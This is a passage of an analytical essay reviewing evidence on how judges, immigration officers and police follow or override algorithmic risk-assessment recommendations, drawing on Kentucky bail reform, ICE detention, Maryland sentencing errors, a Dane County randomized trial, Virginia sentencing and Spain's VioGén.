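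In court, judges also get advice from sources other than a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said that they weighed many factors in setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Judges could therefore rely on an easy recommendation long before they had algorithms. If they are given a score, they might rely on it instead of the prosecutor, or it might have little effect on them. An experiment in which the score is the only advice can't show which would happen.

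Some experiments also give participants immediate feedback. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this explains why laypeople did about as well as COMPAS in a well-known 2018 experiment, since participants did considerably worse in studies without it. Judges get such feedback late, if at all, and never for the people they jail, so they have little chance to learn that a recommendation to jail was wrong.

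Online participants don't face voters or newspapers. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that social accountability reduced automation bias in earlier research, and suggests that this matters for elected judges. If so, judges should follow wrong advice less often than anonymous workers do. But the earlier researchers held people accountable for their performance. A judge who mainly fears blame for releasing someone against a recommendation would be more likely to follow it.

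## Natural experiments: a recommendation introduced and a recommendation removed

Kentucky's House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, 2011, added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail but left the risk scoring unchanged. Albright used the reform to estimate how much a recommendation changes decisions when judges can already hear the risk level behind it. Kentucky's judges are elected and their decisions affect real defendants, so they face pressures that an online task can't reproduce.

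### Kentucky before and after June 2011

Albright studied more than 130,000 initial bail decisions, some from the weeks before the law took effect and the rest from the two years after. Judges might have become more lenient over that period for some other reason, such as crowded jails, so the study used high-risk defendants as a comparison group. The new recommendation didn't apply to them, but a general move toward leniency should have helped them too. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that got the recommendation.

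By this measure, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31 percent, which is an increase of about 50 percent. The rate rose at every score from 0 to 13. The rise was 14.8 percentage points for defendants with a score of 0, from a base of 60 percent, and 10.1 percentage points for those with a score of 13, from a base of 18 percent.

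The law was about 150 pages long and changed policing as well as bail. It directed officers to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, which would have kept some of the mildest cases out of jail. Albright left those offenses out of both periods, so a change in the mix of cases probably doesn't explain the result. The short period before the reform is still a weakness. Kentucky had changed its scoring in March 2011, which leaves less than three months to check whether the two groups were following the same trend.

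Albright also compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 points and those with 14 pose nearly the same risk, but after the reform only those with 13 got the recommendation. But judges also hear "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and the share with a prior felony conviction jumps from around 40 to 60 percent at the line. Those differences existed before the reform too, so Albright subtracted the gap between the groups before the reform from the gap after it.

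| Neighboring groups | Gap before June 2011 | Gap after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate and high risk (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low and moderate risk (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

(The gaps are in percentage points of release without money bail.)

Albright estimates that, for marginal cases at the upper line, the recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 6.2 percentage points. Among defendants who scored 14 points, judges released only 16 percent without money bail, so the relative increase was about 40 percent.

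The lower line helps separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of hearing the risk level. Officers could leave the level out of the call before the reform but had to mention it afterward, so the reform may have given some judges a prediction and a recommendation at once. The recommendation is the same at 5 and 6 points, so the gap between those scores reflects the label alone. That gap was 7.9 percentage points before the reform and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had been using risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 percent, Albright puts the effect of the recommendation at 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30 to 40 percent.

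That range is less certain than it looks because it treats the 80 percent as exact. The figure is based on a small amount of data from before the reform, and the 2.0-point change behind it could easily be due to chance. If judges had been using the levels in only half of cases, the same arithmetic would put the lower end of the range at about zero.

Albright's check on defendants who were arrested for a misdemeanor and had no risk factors, about 7 percent of cases, doesn't depend on this calculation. A judge hardly needs a score to see that these defendants are low risk, but their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. This is the best evidence that the recommendation had an effect of its own.

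### How much saved effort can explain

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the median judge in Kentucky overrode the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Some judges released more than 70 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others released almost none that way. The requirement to give a reason for overriding can't have been much of an obstacle, since one as short as "flight risk" was enough.

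The effort of speaking probably accounts for little of the effect. Such a small effort can change a very close decision, but for it to explain the whole rise, about 15 in every 100 defendants would have had to be that close to the judge's threshold, including many with no record and many with a pending case. The effort also matters less when the judge has more at stake. A judge who worries that the wrong release could lose her the next election is unlikely to be swayed by having to speak two words.

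The effort of thinking could account for more. A judge who hears that the recommendation is release may stop weighing the case sooner. If that happened, calls should have become shorter, especially those that ended in release. Albright couldn't check this because the court data don't include what judges and officers discussed. Judges may also be put off by the small discomfort of having to come up with a respectable-sounding reason, but this takes no time and is closer to accountability than to convenience.

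### Blame and its rivals

Albright's preferred explanation is liability. Judges in Albright's model fear public blame for a release that goes wrong. When the legislature has recommended release, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature," as Albright told McKay.

Anecdotes suggest that officials look for protection from blame and that critics seize on departures from a risk assessment tool. Albright cites judges in New York City who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who went on to commit a lethal crime, partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. But the New York judges thought the law left them no choice, which gave them better protection from blame than Kentucky's recommendation could offer.

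The Kentucky data test the blame explanation against only one alternative, that recommendations work by informing judges about risk. Judges could already hear the risk level, so under that alternative the recommendation should have changed nothing. Decisions did change, so information about the defendant can't fully explain the effect. But judges heard "moderate" without any probability attached. Some may have taken it as a warning, then learned from the statute that the legislature considered moderate-risk people safe enough to release. Their decisions could then have changed because they understood the scale differently, even though they had learned nothing new about the defendant.

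Ruling out information also leaves several explanations besides blame. A judge may follow a statute because she thinks that is her job, even if no one would criticize her for departing from it. She may have set money bail out of habit until the officer began mentioning an alternative on every call. Or she may be loss averse and treat the recommendation as her reference point. All of these predict more releases for low- and moderate-risk defendants and no change for high-risk ones, which is what Albright found.

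The blame explanation does not quite fit the obviously harmless defendants. If a judge is sure that someone will behave, she has no blame to share with the legislature, so the recommendation should barely affect her. Yet before the reform, judges had required money bail or detention for about a third of these defendants. Perhaps they feared even a small chance of disaster, in which case protection from blame would still matter to them. Habit or local custom seems at least as likely, and a new line in the officer's script could have disrupted either.

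In another version of the abstract, Albright writes only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions." The evidence better supports this broader claim. A state could isolate the effect of having to give a reason, though not the effect of blame, by keeping the same recommendation everywhere and requiring a spoken reason for overriding it only in randomly chosen counties.

### Why few extra people left jail

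Megan Stevenson, a law professor and economist, studied the Kentucky reform before Albright did and found a much smaller effect. According to her brief with Doleac, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Within a couple of years, the release rate was lower than before the reform.

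Most of the difference between 15 points and 4 arises because Albright counted decisions not to require money, while Stevenson and Doleac counted people leaving jail. Many defendants who get money bail pay it, and in Kentucky a judge can reconsider bail for anyone still in jail after 24 hours. Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate that, of every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants before the reform, judges released about 31 without money bail at the first decision, another 32 got out some other way, and 37 stayed in jail.

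Suppose judges drop money bail for 15 of the 69 people who would otherwise have faced it. If those 15 were typical of the group, about 8 of them would have stayed in jail without the change. The number released actually rose by only 4, which suggests that judges tended to follow the recommendation for people who would have got out anyway. If so, the recommendation changed many decisions but did little for the people its designers most wanted to help. This reading is only plausible, because the two studies used different samples.

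The effect on decisions also faded. The Intercept reports Stevenson's finding that release without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but that more than half of this gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she said. Kentucky replaced its checklist with the PSA just after Albright's data end in June 2013, so the new tool may have caused part of the later decline.

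Overriding the recommendation took the same few words in 2016 as in 2011, so if judges had been following it to save those words, it is hard to see why they stopped. Overriding might have become easier with practice. Judges may also have treated the new law as an instruction at first, then gradually found that nothing happened to colleagues who ignored it.

Stevenson and Doleac give more weight to elections. They suggest that a low risk score could in theory give judges "political cover" to be lenient. In New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges, jail populations fell sharply after a reform that included risk assessment. That fits their argument, but New Jersey overhauled its whole bail system at the same time. Virginia's judges, whom the legislature appoints, hardly changed their sentencing when the state introduced a risk tool.

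### Immigration detention after the tool stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made the opposite change to Kentucky's. Since 2013 the agency has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to hold immigrants during deportation proceedings. The software uses database records and interview answers to rate each person's danger to the public and risk of flight, and produces a recommendation. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes how an officer agrees with the recommendation or gives reasons for disagreeing before a supervisor makes the final decision.

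The tool originally had four possible outputs: release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, and referral to a supervisor. ICE removed the bond option in February 2015. On June 5, 2017, it removed release as well and made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, looked for a sudden change in decisions on June 5. The people ICE took into custody just before that date were presumably much like those it took in just after, so a sudden change should be due to something that changed that day. The share of people ICE released, either outright or on bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent. Officers disagreed with detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, although the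 tool was issuing many more of them. When officers chose release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release people but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. The effort of disagreeing can't explain this difference, because officers had to give reasons for overriding either kind of recommendation.

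A preference for detention, fear of blame for a bad release, and obedience to superiors could each produce the imbalance. Hausman suggests that the cause may be officers' lack of independence, since they, unlike judges, answer to supervisors. The release recommendation still affected these officers' decisions, even though they rejected it most of the time. They seem to have treated it as permission to release a minority of people whom they would otherwise have held.

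The ICE case is weaker evidence than Kentucky's about the effect of recommendations themselves. ICE changed how the tool scored flight risk at the same time as it changed the recommendations, and Hausman acknowledges that he can't separate the effects of the two changes. Sending fewer cases to supervisors may have mattered too.

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, said that it had removed "release" to bring the tool into line with President Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The order, which called for an end to "catch and release," dated from early in the administration, so by itself it doesn't explain a sudden jump in June. But officers may have read the software change as an instruction from management to carry out the order, and in that case they were following orders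 more than the tool's recommendation.

In the New York area, practice seems to have changed before the software did. Koulish and Evans analyzed 33,413 cases from that office and found that officers began rejecting the tool's release recommendations in February 2017, four months before ICE removed them. They argue that the June update formalized an existing no-release policy. This is compatible with a further national drop on June 5, but it makes it less likely that the policy began with the software.

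ICE had previously adjusted the tool to suit its staff. According to Koulish and Evans, a December 2013 revision accommodated disagreements between the tool's recommendations and supervisors' final decisions. An agency that rewrites its recommendations to match what employees already do will have a high acceptance rate even if nobody defers to the tool.

HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* gives the main figures from a 2024 report by the department's inspector general. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the tool recommended detention for 339,478 people, and ICE released about 3 percent of them anyway. The inspectors examined 266 of those releases and found that officers and supervisors had not adequately justified 190. A weak reason was evidently often enough to get someone released, so paperwork alone is unlikely to have kept the other 97 percent in detention.

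The inspectors sampled only releases that went against the tool's recommendation. An officer who follows a recommendation to detain doesn't have to explain a disagreement, so auditors can't fault the officer for explaining it inadequately. Officers who expect such audits have a good reason to accept recommendations to detain, even when they disagree.

Staff could also skip the tool. In fiscal year 2023, ICE did not complete an assessment for a third of the people it detained. The Newark and New York offices completed all of theirs, while Denver completed about a quarter. Officers in Houston, which completed 31 percent, said each field office had the authority to "do things their way." The office responsible for overseeing the process had disbanded in January 2017, and ICE had never reassigned the job. The 3 percent figure therefore covers only cases where staff used the tool, and offices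 that rarely used it may have treated its recommendations differently.

### When the recommendation is an arithmetic mistake

Kentucky's legislators and ICE's managers chose their recommendations deliberately, so neither case shows how officials respond to a recommendation made by mistake. In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011) found many such recommendations in Maryland, where lawyers filled in a worksheet for the sentencing judge. The lawyers added up points for the crime and for the offender's history, then looked up the recommended sentence range in a grid, which had 120 cells for violent crimes. About one worksheet in ten contained an error.

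The researchers recalculated the ranges for 17,052 men aged 18 to 35 whom Maryland courts had sentenced for a single offense between 2001 and 2004. When the numbers didn't match, assistants pulled the original form to make sure the mistake was on the paper the judge had seen and not in the later database. The director of the state's sentencing commission then reviewed 100 of the apparent errors and agreed with all but 11, and the researchers used his comments to refine their criteria.

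Worksheet errors help separate the influence of guidelines from simple agreement. Suppose the guidelines recommend five years for a robbery and the judge gives five. The judge might have chosen that sentence anyway. But if an error on the worksheet raises the recommendation to seven years, and judges in such cases give longer sentences than in otherwise similar cases without the error, the error probably caused the extra time.

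In drug cases, sentences were about 12 days longer for each additional month in the recommendation, but only about 6 days longer for each month added by mistake. So roughly half of the guidelines' apparent influence was real, and the rest reflected judges' existing agreement with them. In violent cases, mistakes that made the recommendation too high had a similarly reduced effect, but judges responded more strongly to mistakes that made it too low. A typical low error took 18 months off the recommendation and nearly 8 months off the sentence, while a typical high error added 27 months to the recommendation and about 4 to the sentence. Tentative evidence suggests that parole boards later undid some of these effects.

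The worksheet can't have influenced Maryland judges by saving them the effort of a justification, because they could ignore the guidelines without giving one, and more than half of sentences fell outside the recommended range. Anchoring is a better explanation, since a sentencing judge has to pick a number and the worksheet gives the top and bottom of a range. But relying on the worksheet was also fairly reasonable, because both lawyers were supposed to have agreed to it and it was right nine times out of ten. These judges made something like commission errors, though a person had done the calculation instead of a machine, but that doesn't show they relied on the worksheet too much.

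Some of the effect may have come from plea bargaining rather than from judges. Prosecutors and defense lawyers based their negotiations on the same worksheets, so a wrong number could have shaped the deal before the judge saw the case. Each side also had a reason to catch only the mistakes that hurt it. If some of the errors left uncorrected suited both lawyers, the errors were not quite as random as the method requires.

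Bushway and colleagues found no evidence that mistaken recommendations changed sentences for property crimes. They think this is because judges see so many thefts and burglaries that they have their own sense of the right punishment. The guidelines had more influence on sentences for rarer crimes with more complicated rules. Yet Kentucky's judges made bail decisions constantly, and a recommendation still influenced those decisions. Experience with thefts can help a judge notice that a number on a worksheet is wrong. Kentucky's judges may have been responding instead to what the legislature wanted them to do about bail, which they couldn't learn from experience.

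## Court records and a randomized trial: how far judges follow risk scores

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, calculated a risk score called the PSA for people in custody awaiting a first hearing. They showed it to the official setting bail only if the case number was even. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, so nobody could choose which defendants had their scores shown. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) call this the first real-world randomized trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*.

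The county was also changing its drug testing and court reminders during those years. These changes affected both groups alike, whereas they could have distorted the result of a before-and-after study like those of Kentucky and ICE.

### One commissioner and a printout

The printout listed the PSA scores, the criminal history behind them, and a recommendation from the county's table. Researchers sorted the recommendations into signature bonds, which release a defendant on a promise to return, and cash bail, which the defendant must pay before release.

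Officials called commissioners run these hearings. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that one commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the "overwhelming majority" of them during the trial. The trial is therefore mostly evidence about his decisions.

Each hearing took three to seven minutes. Hanson reread the charges and the police affidavit on a computer, listened to a prosecutor and a public defender, and announced his decision. When there was a printout, both lawyers had copies, and he often asked them to explain why they disagreed with it. If neither he nor the lawyers mentioned it, a staff member in the courtroom often did. It would have been hard to ignore the recommendation without anyone noticing.

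Hanson told the researchers that he looked first at the score for missing court and the record of missed dates behind it. He then checked for a pending case, which the prosecutor didn't always know about, and looked at the score for new crime. He paid less attention to the recommendation because he suspected that it came from a debate about community standards that people hadn't had time to prepare for.

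So the printout gave him facts as well as advice. If he changed a decision because he learned of a pending case, the change wasn't automation bias. Kentucky's reform came much closer to adding only a recommendation.

### What the printout changed

The published analyses cover 1,891 cases from the first year, one per person. Staff calculated a recommendation in every case, including those where Hanson never saw it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) could therefore compare how often his decisions matched the recommendation with and without the printout.

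| PSA recommendation | Decision matched it, no printout | Decision matched it, printout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| All cases | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |

Most of the agreement with the PSA's recommendations would have occurred without the printout. Decisions matched the recommendation in 70 percent of the hearings held without it, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that figure as the rate for judges who received it. Imposing cash bail on a random quarter of defendants, about Hanson's own rate, would have matched the recommendation about 57 percent of the time.

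The printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), eliminating a little under a fifth of the disagreements. Chance is an unlikely explanation. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, seeing a computer's prediction also reduced online participants' disagreements with it by about a fifth, after subtracting answers that moved away from the prediction. The two tasks differ in many ways, but nothing in this comparison suggests that an experienced official was much harder to sway than laypeople.

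Imai and colleagues found that the printout had little overall effect on decisions in the same cases, even though agreement rose. Each group had 705 signature bonds, because some defendants moved to cash bail when the PSA recommended it and a similar number moved the other way. An auditor tracking only the rate of cash bail would have concluded that the printout had no effect.

With the printout, agreement rose by 8 points for cash bail and 3 points for signature bonds. The pull toward the harsher recommendation looks stronger by that measure, but cash bail also had more room for change, because decisions made without the printout had departed from those recommendations far more often. As a share of disagreements, the printout's effect was smaller for cash bail, where it removed about 15 percent, than for signature bonds, where it removed 23 percent. The numbers are too small to tell which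 pull was stronger.

Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County hearing in which the recommendation seems to have been the tiebreaker. The defendant was accused of punching a woman and taking her phone when she called 911, and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail, and the defense wanted a signature bond. The official, Asmus, said "I think it's a close call" and ordered the signature bond, saying he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment."

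When a case is close, the judge sees little harm in following the recommendation, because he thinks either decision is defensible. If the printout mostly changed close calls, it could have changed a fair number of decisions without producing many that the judge would have considered wrong.

### Whether the decisions improved

In December 2019, the researchers asked Hanson what he would say if the printout turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new crimes or time in jail. "I'd be astonished," he replied. He called the PSA "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions.

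Ben-Michael and colleagues tested this by counting two kinds of mistake. One is giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime. The other is imposing cash bail on someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because we never learn how someone given cash bail would have behaved without it.

Random assignment partly solves this problem because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. If the printout raises the share of defendants who get a signature bond and behave, it must lower by the same amount the share who get cash bail needlessly. Researchers can therefore estimate how much the printout changes the error rate without knowing the rate itself.

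Among defendants given a signature bond without the printout, 487 made their court dates and 218 missed one. With the printout, 484 made their dates and 221 missed one. In a simple comparison of these counts, errors about missing court rose by less than 1 percentage point with the printout. By the same calculation, errors about new crimes fell by just under 2 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for defendants' characteristics, found no statistically significant change in errors for any outcome.

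They describe their estimates as relatively precise, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial reasonably powered. Both descriptions seem too generous for this question. The margin of error in the simple comparison is about 7 points either way, though the adjustment may narrow it somewhat. The printout changed about 6 percent of decisions on net. Even if every change had corrected a mistake, errors would have fallen by only about 6 points, and the first year's data might not have shown a drop of that size, or a similar amount of harm.

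*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, from all 30 months of cases. The printout again moved decisions modestly toward the recommendations. For example, defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime got a signature bond 45 percent of the time with the printout and 58 percent without it. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

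But the printout made no detectable difference to new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. New crimes occurred in 28 percent of cases with the printout and 27 percent of cases without it.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, the PSA didn't separate risky defendants from safe ones well in Dane County, where people with different scores missed court at similar rates. Second, bail seemed to change few people's behavior. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave under a lenient decision but not under a stricter one. If the printout changed 6 percent of decisions, and 5 percent of those involved such a person, the printout would have changed the outcome in about 3 cases per 1,000. No trial of this size could detect so small an effect, whether the official used the tool wisely or badly.

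Following the PSA every time would probably have led to worse decisions. It recommended cash bail for 36 percent of defendants, while the commissioners imposed it on about 25 percent. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that always following the recommendations would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail. This comparison counts both kinds of mistake equally, and it tests the county's table along with the PSA's scores. A table that recommended cash bail less often might have done better with the same scores.

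### What a trial with one judge can miss

Hanson thought he got better over time at guessing what the PSA would have shown in the odd-numbered cases. If he acted on those guesses, the PSA influenced decisions in both groups, and the trial understates its effect.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, identify a related problem with the trial's analysis, which assumes that a judge's response to a score doesn't depend on how many scores he saw in earlier cases. A judge who gets scores in only half his cases may largely ignore them because he prefers to treat everyone the same way, but he might use them routinely if he got one in every case.

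In the simplest version of their model, the chance that a judge follows the tool when he would otherwise disagree with it is:

b + a × (share of earlier cases in which he saw the tool)

Suppose b is 0.1 and a is 0.2. In a trial that shows a judge the tool in half of his cases, he follows it in 20 percent of disagreements. If the court then adopts it for every case, he follows it in 30 percent, so the trial would have found only two-thirds of the effect.

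A trial can also overstate the effect of full adoption. A court can detain or supervise only so many people, so a judge who sees many "high risk" ratings may begin to discount them. He would discount them less in a trial that shows him half as many ratings as full adoption would. In a third version of the model, the judge loses trust as he sees the tool make mistakes.

Imai and colleagues tested whether giving the judge a printout in earlier cases affected decisions in later ones and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu argue that this test would miss a judge's response to the overall share of cases with printouts. The test reshuffles which cases had a printout, but about half of them have one in every reshuffle, so the share stays about the same.

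As a remedy, Raji and Liu propose giving some judges the tool in every case and others in none. That requires many judges, and Dane County had essentially one. They simulated such designs with the Dane County data, and the estimated effect on decisions changed by up to a factor of ten for some groups of defendants. Because the simulated judges behaved as the model assumes, the simulations show how much the design could matter but don't measure how much it mattered in the actual trial.

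The county ended randomization before the final results were in. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. Comparing decisions before and after that date could in principle test whether seeing the tool every time made commissioners follow it more, but the pandemic began soon afterward and would make the comparison hard to trust.

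### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's records cover many judges over several years. In 2003, the state introduced a tool that recommended an alternative to jail or prison for people convicted of nonviolent felonies who scored below a cutoff. In their 2018 brief, Stevenson and Doleac wrote that it hardly changed sentencing. Their full study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), shows that the tool led to longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter ones for those with low scores, so the average hardly changed.

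Sentences also jumped at the cutoff, where risk barely changes, so the recommendation itself probably influenced judges. But Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable fall in incarceration or gain in public safety, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status, employment and race were robust predictors of judges' departures from the tool. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants got longer ones.

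Judges were more lenient with young defendants, who are more likely than older ones to reoffend. Many judges think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime, and a sentence is partly a judgment about blame, which the tool left out. So although this leniency is a mistake if only prediction matters, these judges may have understood the risk and decided that something else mattered more. The longer sentences for Black defendants are harder to defend that way, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think they may reflect bias against an out-group.

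Following the tool's recommendations might not have made Virginia safer. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed them, and found less incarceration, shorter sentences and slightly more reoffending. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons for imprisoning some of those in prison, the true increase in reoffending would be larger.

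The fading influence is evidence against the common worry that judges will gradually stop thinking and let the tool decide. The effect of Kentucky's recommendation faded too. But a tool's average influence can fall because some judges abandon it, even if others rely on it as much as ever.

### Whether overrides help

A judge who overrides an algorithm's recommendation may have information the algorithm lacks, or may be adding mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tried to find out which is more common among 62 bail judges. Courts assigned cases to these judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. This makes it possible to compare the judges' overrides with the algorithm's recommendations, even though nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

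The 2022 working paper reported that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who review the version published in 2025 as *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, say only that a subset of judges did better. If the 90 percent figure is about right, that subset is around six judges, too few to support firm conclusions about what good judges do.

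The researchers looked for an explanation in the case reports, which contained information such as homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. They trained a machine learning model to predict each judge's decisions, then added this information. The model got better at predicting the decisions of the more successful judges, which suggests that those judges were using the information. It got worse at predicting the decisions of the others.

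The two groups also seemed to respond to different facts. The more successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although that is a weak predictor of whether someone will get into trouble.

An out-of-state address sounds like a good reason to expect a missed court date. If a court requires judges to give reasons for overriding the tool, a judge could cite the address and satisfy the rule while making a worse decision than the tool recommended.

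For most of these judges, the bigger problem seems to have been rejecting good recommendations, though they may also have followed bad ones. A judge may mistakenly override the tool because of an out-of-state address in one case, then accept its advice in the next without noticing a threat in the police report, and a study of overrides would detect only the first mistake.

In Dane County, by contrast, the tool alone did worse than the official. The studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in their tools, courts and measures of error. But given both results, it is unsafe to assume that either judges or algorithms generally make better decisions.

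### Judges who ignore the tool

For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania about a new risk assessment tool for sentencing. Judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, calling it "useless" and "a waste of time".

Pruss doesn't think distrust of algorithms explains this. The state's sentencing commission had changed the tool after years of opposition, information about it didn't reach judges reliably, and counties had different customs for the background reports that judges read before sentencing.

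Some of these judges barely encountered a recommendation, so we can't conclude that they could resist a persuasive one. In Kentucky an officer reads the recommendation over the phone, and in Dane County a staff member brought up the printout if nobody else did. How a court delivers a recommendation may matter as much as what judges think of algorithms.

Judges' reports about their own habits are also uncertain evidence. Hanson said he paid less attention to the recommendation, yet his decisions moved toward it when he had the printout. He could have been responding to the scores, as he said, or the recommendation could have influenced him more than he realized. The pilots who "remembered" cues that never appeared are a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

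### Testing the claim that over-reliance is unproven

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They say the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance, and that the tools' declining influence in Virginia should calm fears of automation bias. They acknowledge that good studies cover only a few tools, mostly in the United States, and that their literature search wasn't exhaustive.

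The first part of this conclusion holds up fairly well for court averages. The strongest evidence against it is a meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies, which found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. If half of defendants would be incarcerated without a tool, that ratio implies about 39 percent would be with one, a sizable reduction. For reoffending, the odds ratio of 0.85 would lower a rate of 30 percent to about 27 percent.

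But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall evidence low in quality. Courts often adopt a tool as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people, so researchers who compare results before and after adoption can easily credit the tool with the whole change. Dane County's randomized trial found no change in days spent in jail.

The conclusion about over-reliance is weaker, because an override rate, like an acceptance rate, doesn't show which recommendations a judge rejected. A judge who overrides 30 of 100 recommendations looks independent even if she followed 18 of the 20 that were wrong.

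People can also follow one kind of recommendation more than another. ICE officers rejected most recommendations to release people and almost none to detain them. A single override rate would combine both kinds and hide how rarely the officers rejected detention recommendations.

The Dane County results hint that judges relied too much on the scores. When judges had the printout, defendants who scored 5 for new crime got a signature bond 13 percentage points less often, although the scores there did a poor job of distinguishing people who would get into trouble from people who wouldn't. A score that carries little information shouldn't change many decisions, so a shift of 13 points may be too much.

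This is only a hint, because Danser and colleagues chose that score as an example, and the changes at other scores may have been smaller. The printout also contained verified criminal history, which could have justified some of the stricter decisions. Most of the additional bail was $500 or less, which many defendants could presumably pay.

Better evidence would come from cases in which staff miscalculated the score, as they did on some of the Maryland worksheets that Bushway and colleagues studied. The PSA depends on staff searching several databases for old convictions and missed court dates, so some printouts must contain errors. Researchers could recalculate the scores and check whether judges noticed the errors.

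## Agency records: how police, prison and immigration staff treat recommendations

Spanish police change their software's risk score in about 5 percent of domestic violence cases, and prison staff in Catalonia depart from theirs in about 3 percent. The median Kentucky judge, by contrast, overrode the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. The agency and judicial figures don't measure quite the same thing, though, and the agency figures don't include how many accepted scores were wrong.

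### VioGén and the 95 percent figure

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to help police protect women who report violence by a current or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, which had 35 questions in 2024, including whether the man used a weapon or tried to control the woman's behavior. The software then rates the risk of further violence as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme.

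Each risk level comes with a set of protection measures. A woman at extreme risk gets police protection around the clock, while one at low risk may get little more than safety advice and occasional phone calls. The rating works much like a recommendation, because accepting it largely settles what the police will do.

Officers can raise the risk level if they think a woman is in more danger than the software indicates, but they can't lower it. This inflates the acceptance rate. Suppose officers disagree with 10 of every 100 ratings, finding five too high and five too low. They can change only the five they find too low, so the records will show 95 percent acceptance even if no officer defers to the software.

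Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré attributed the 95 percent figure to officials in *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe*, the July 2024 New York Times investigation that made it widely known. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, had already given the same figure in an external audit in 2022. Eticas had no access to the system's internal data, so its audit doesn't independently confirm the number. The figure is best read as a rough official one for the years before 2022.

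### What the killings can show

The New York Times also reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. This is not strong evidence that police trusted the software too much, because most women in the system had those ratings, including about 83 percent of active cases in 2024. If the ratings had carried no information, we would expect about 81 of the 98 victims to have been rated at negligible or low risk.

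By this rough comparison, women rated medium or above were nearly four times as likely to be killed as women with lower ratings. The true difference could be larger, because extra protection for women with higher ratings presumably prevented some killings, or smaller, because the 83 percent describes cases open in 2024, while the killings go back years.

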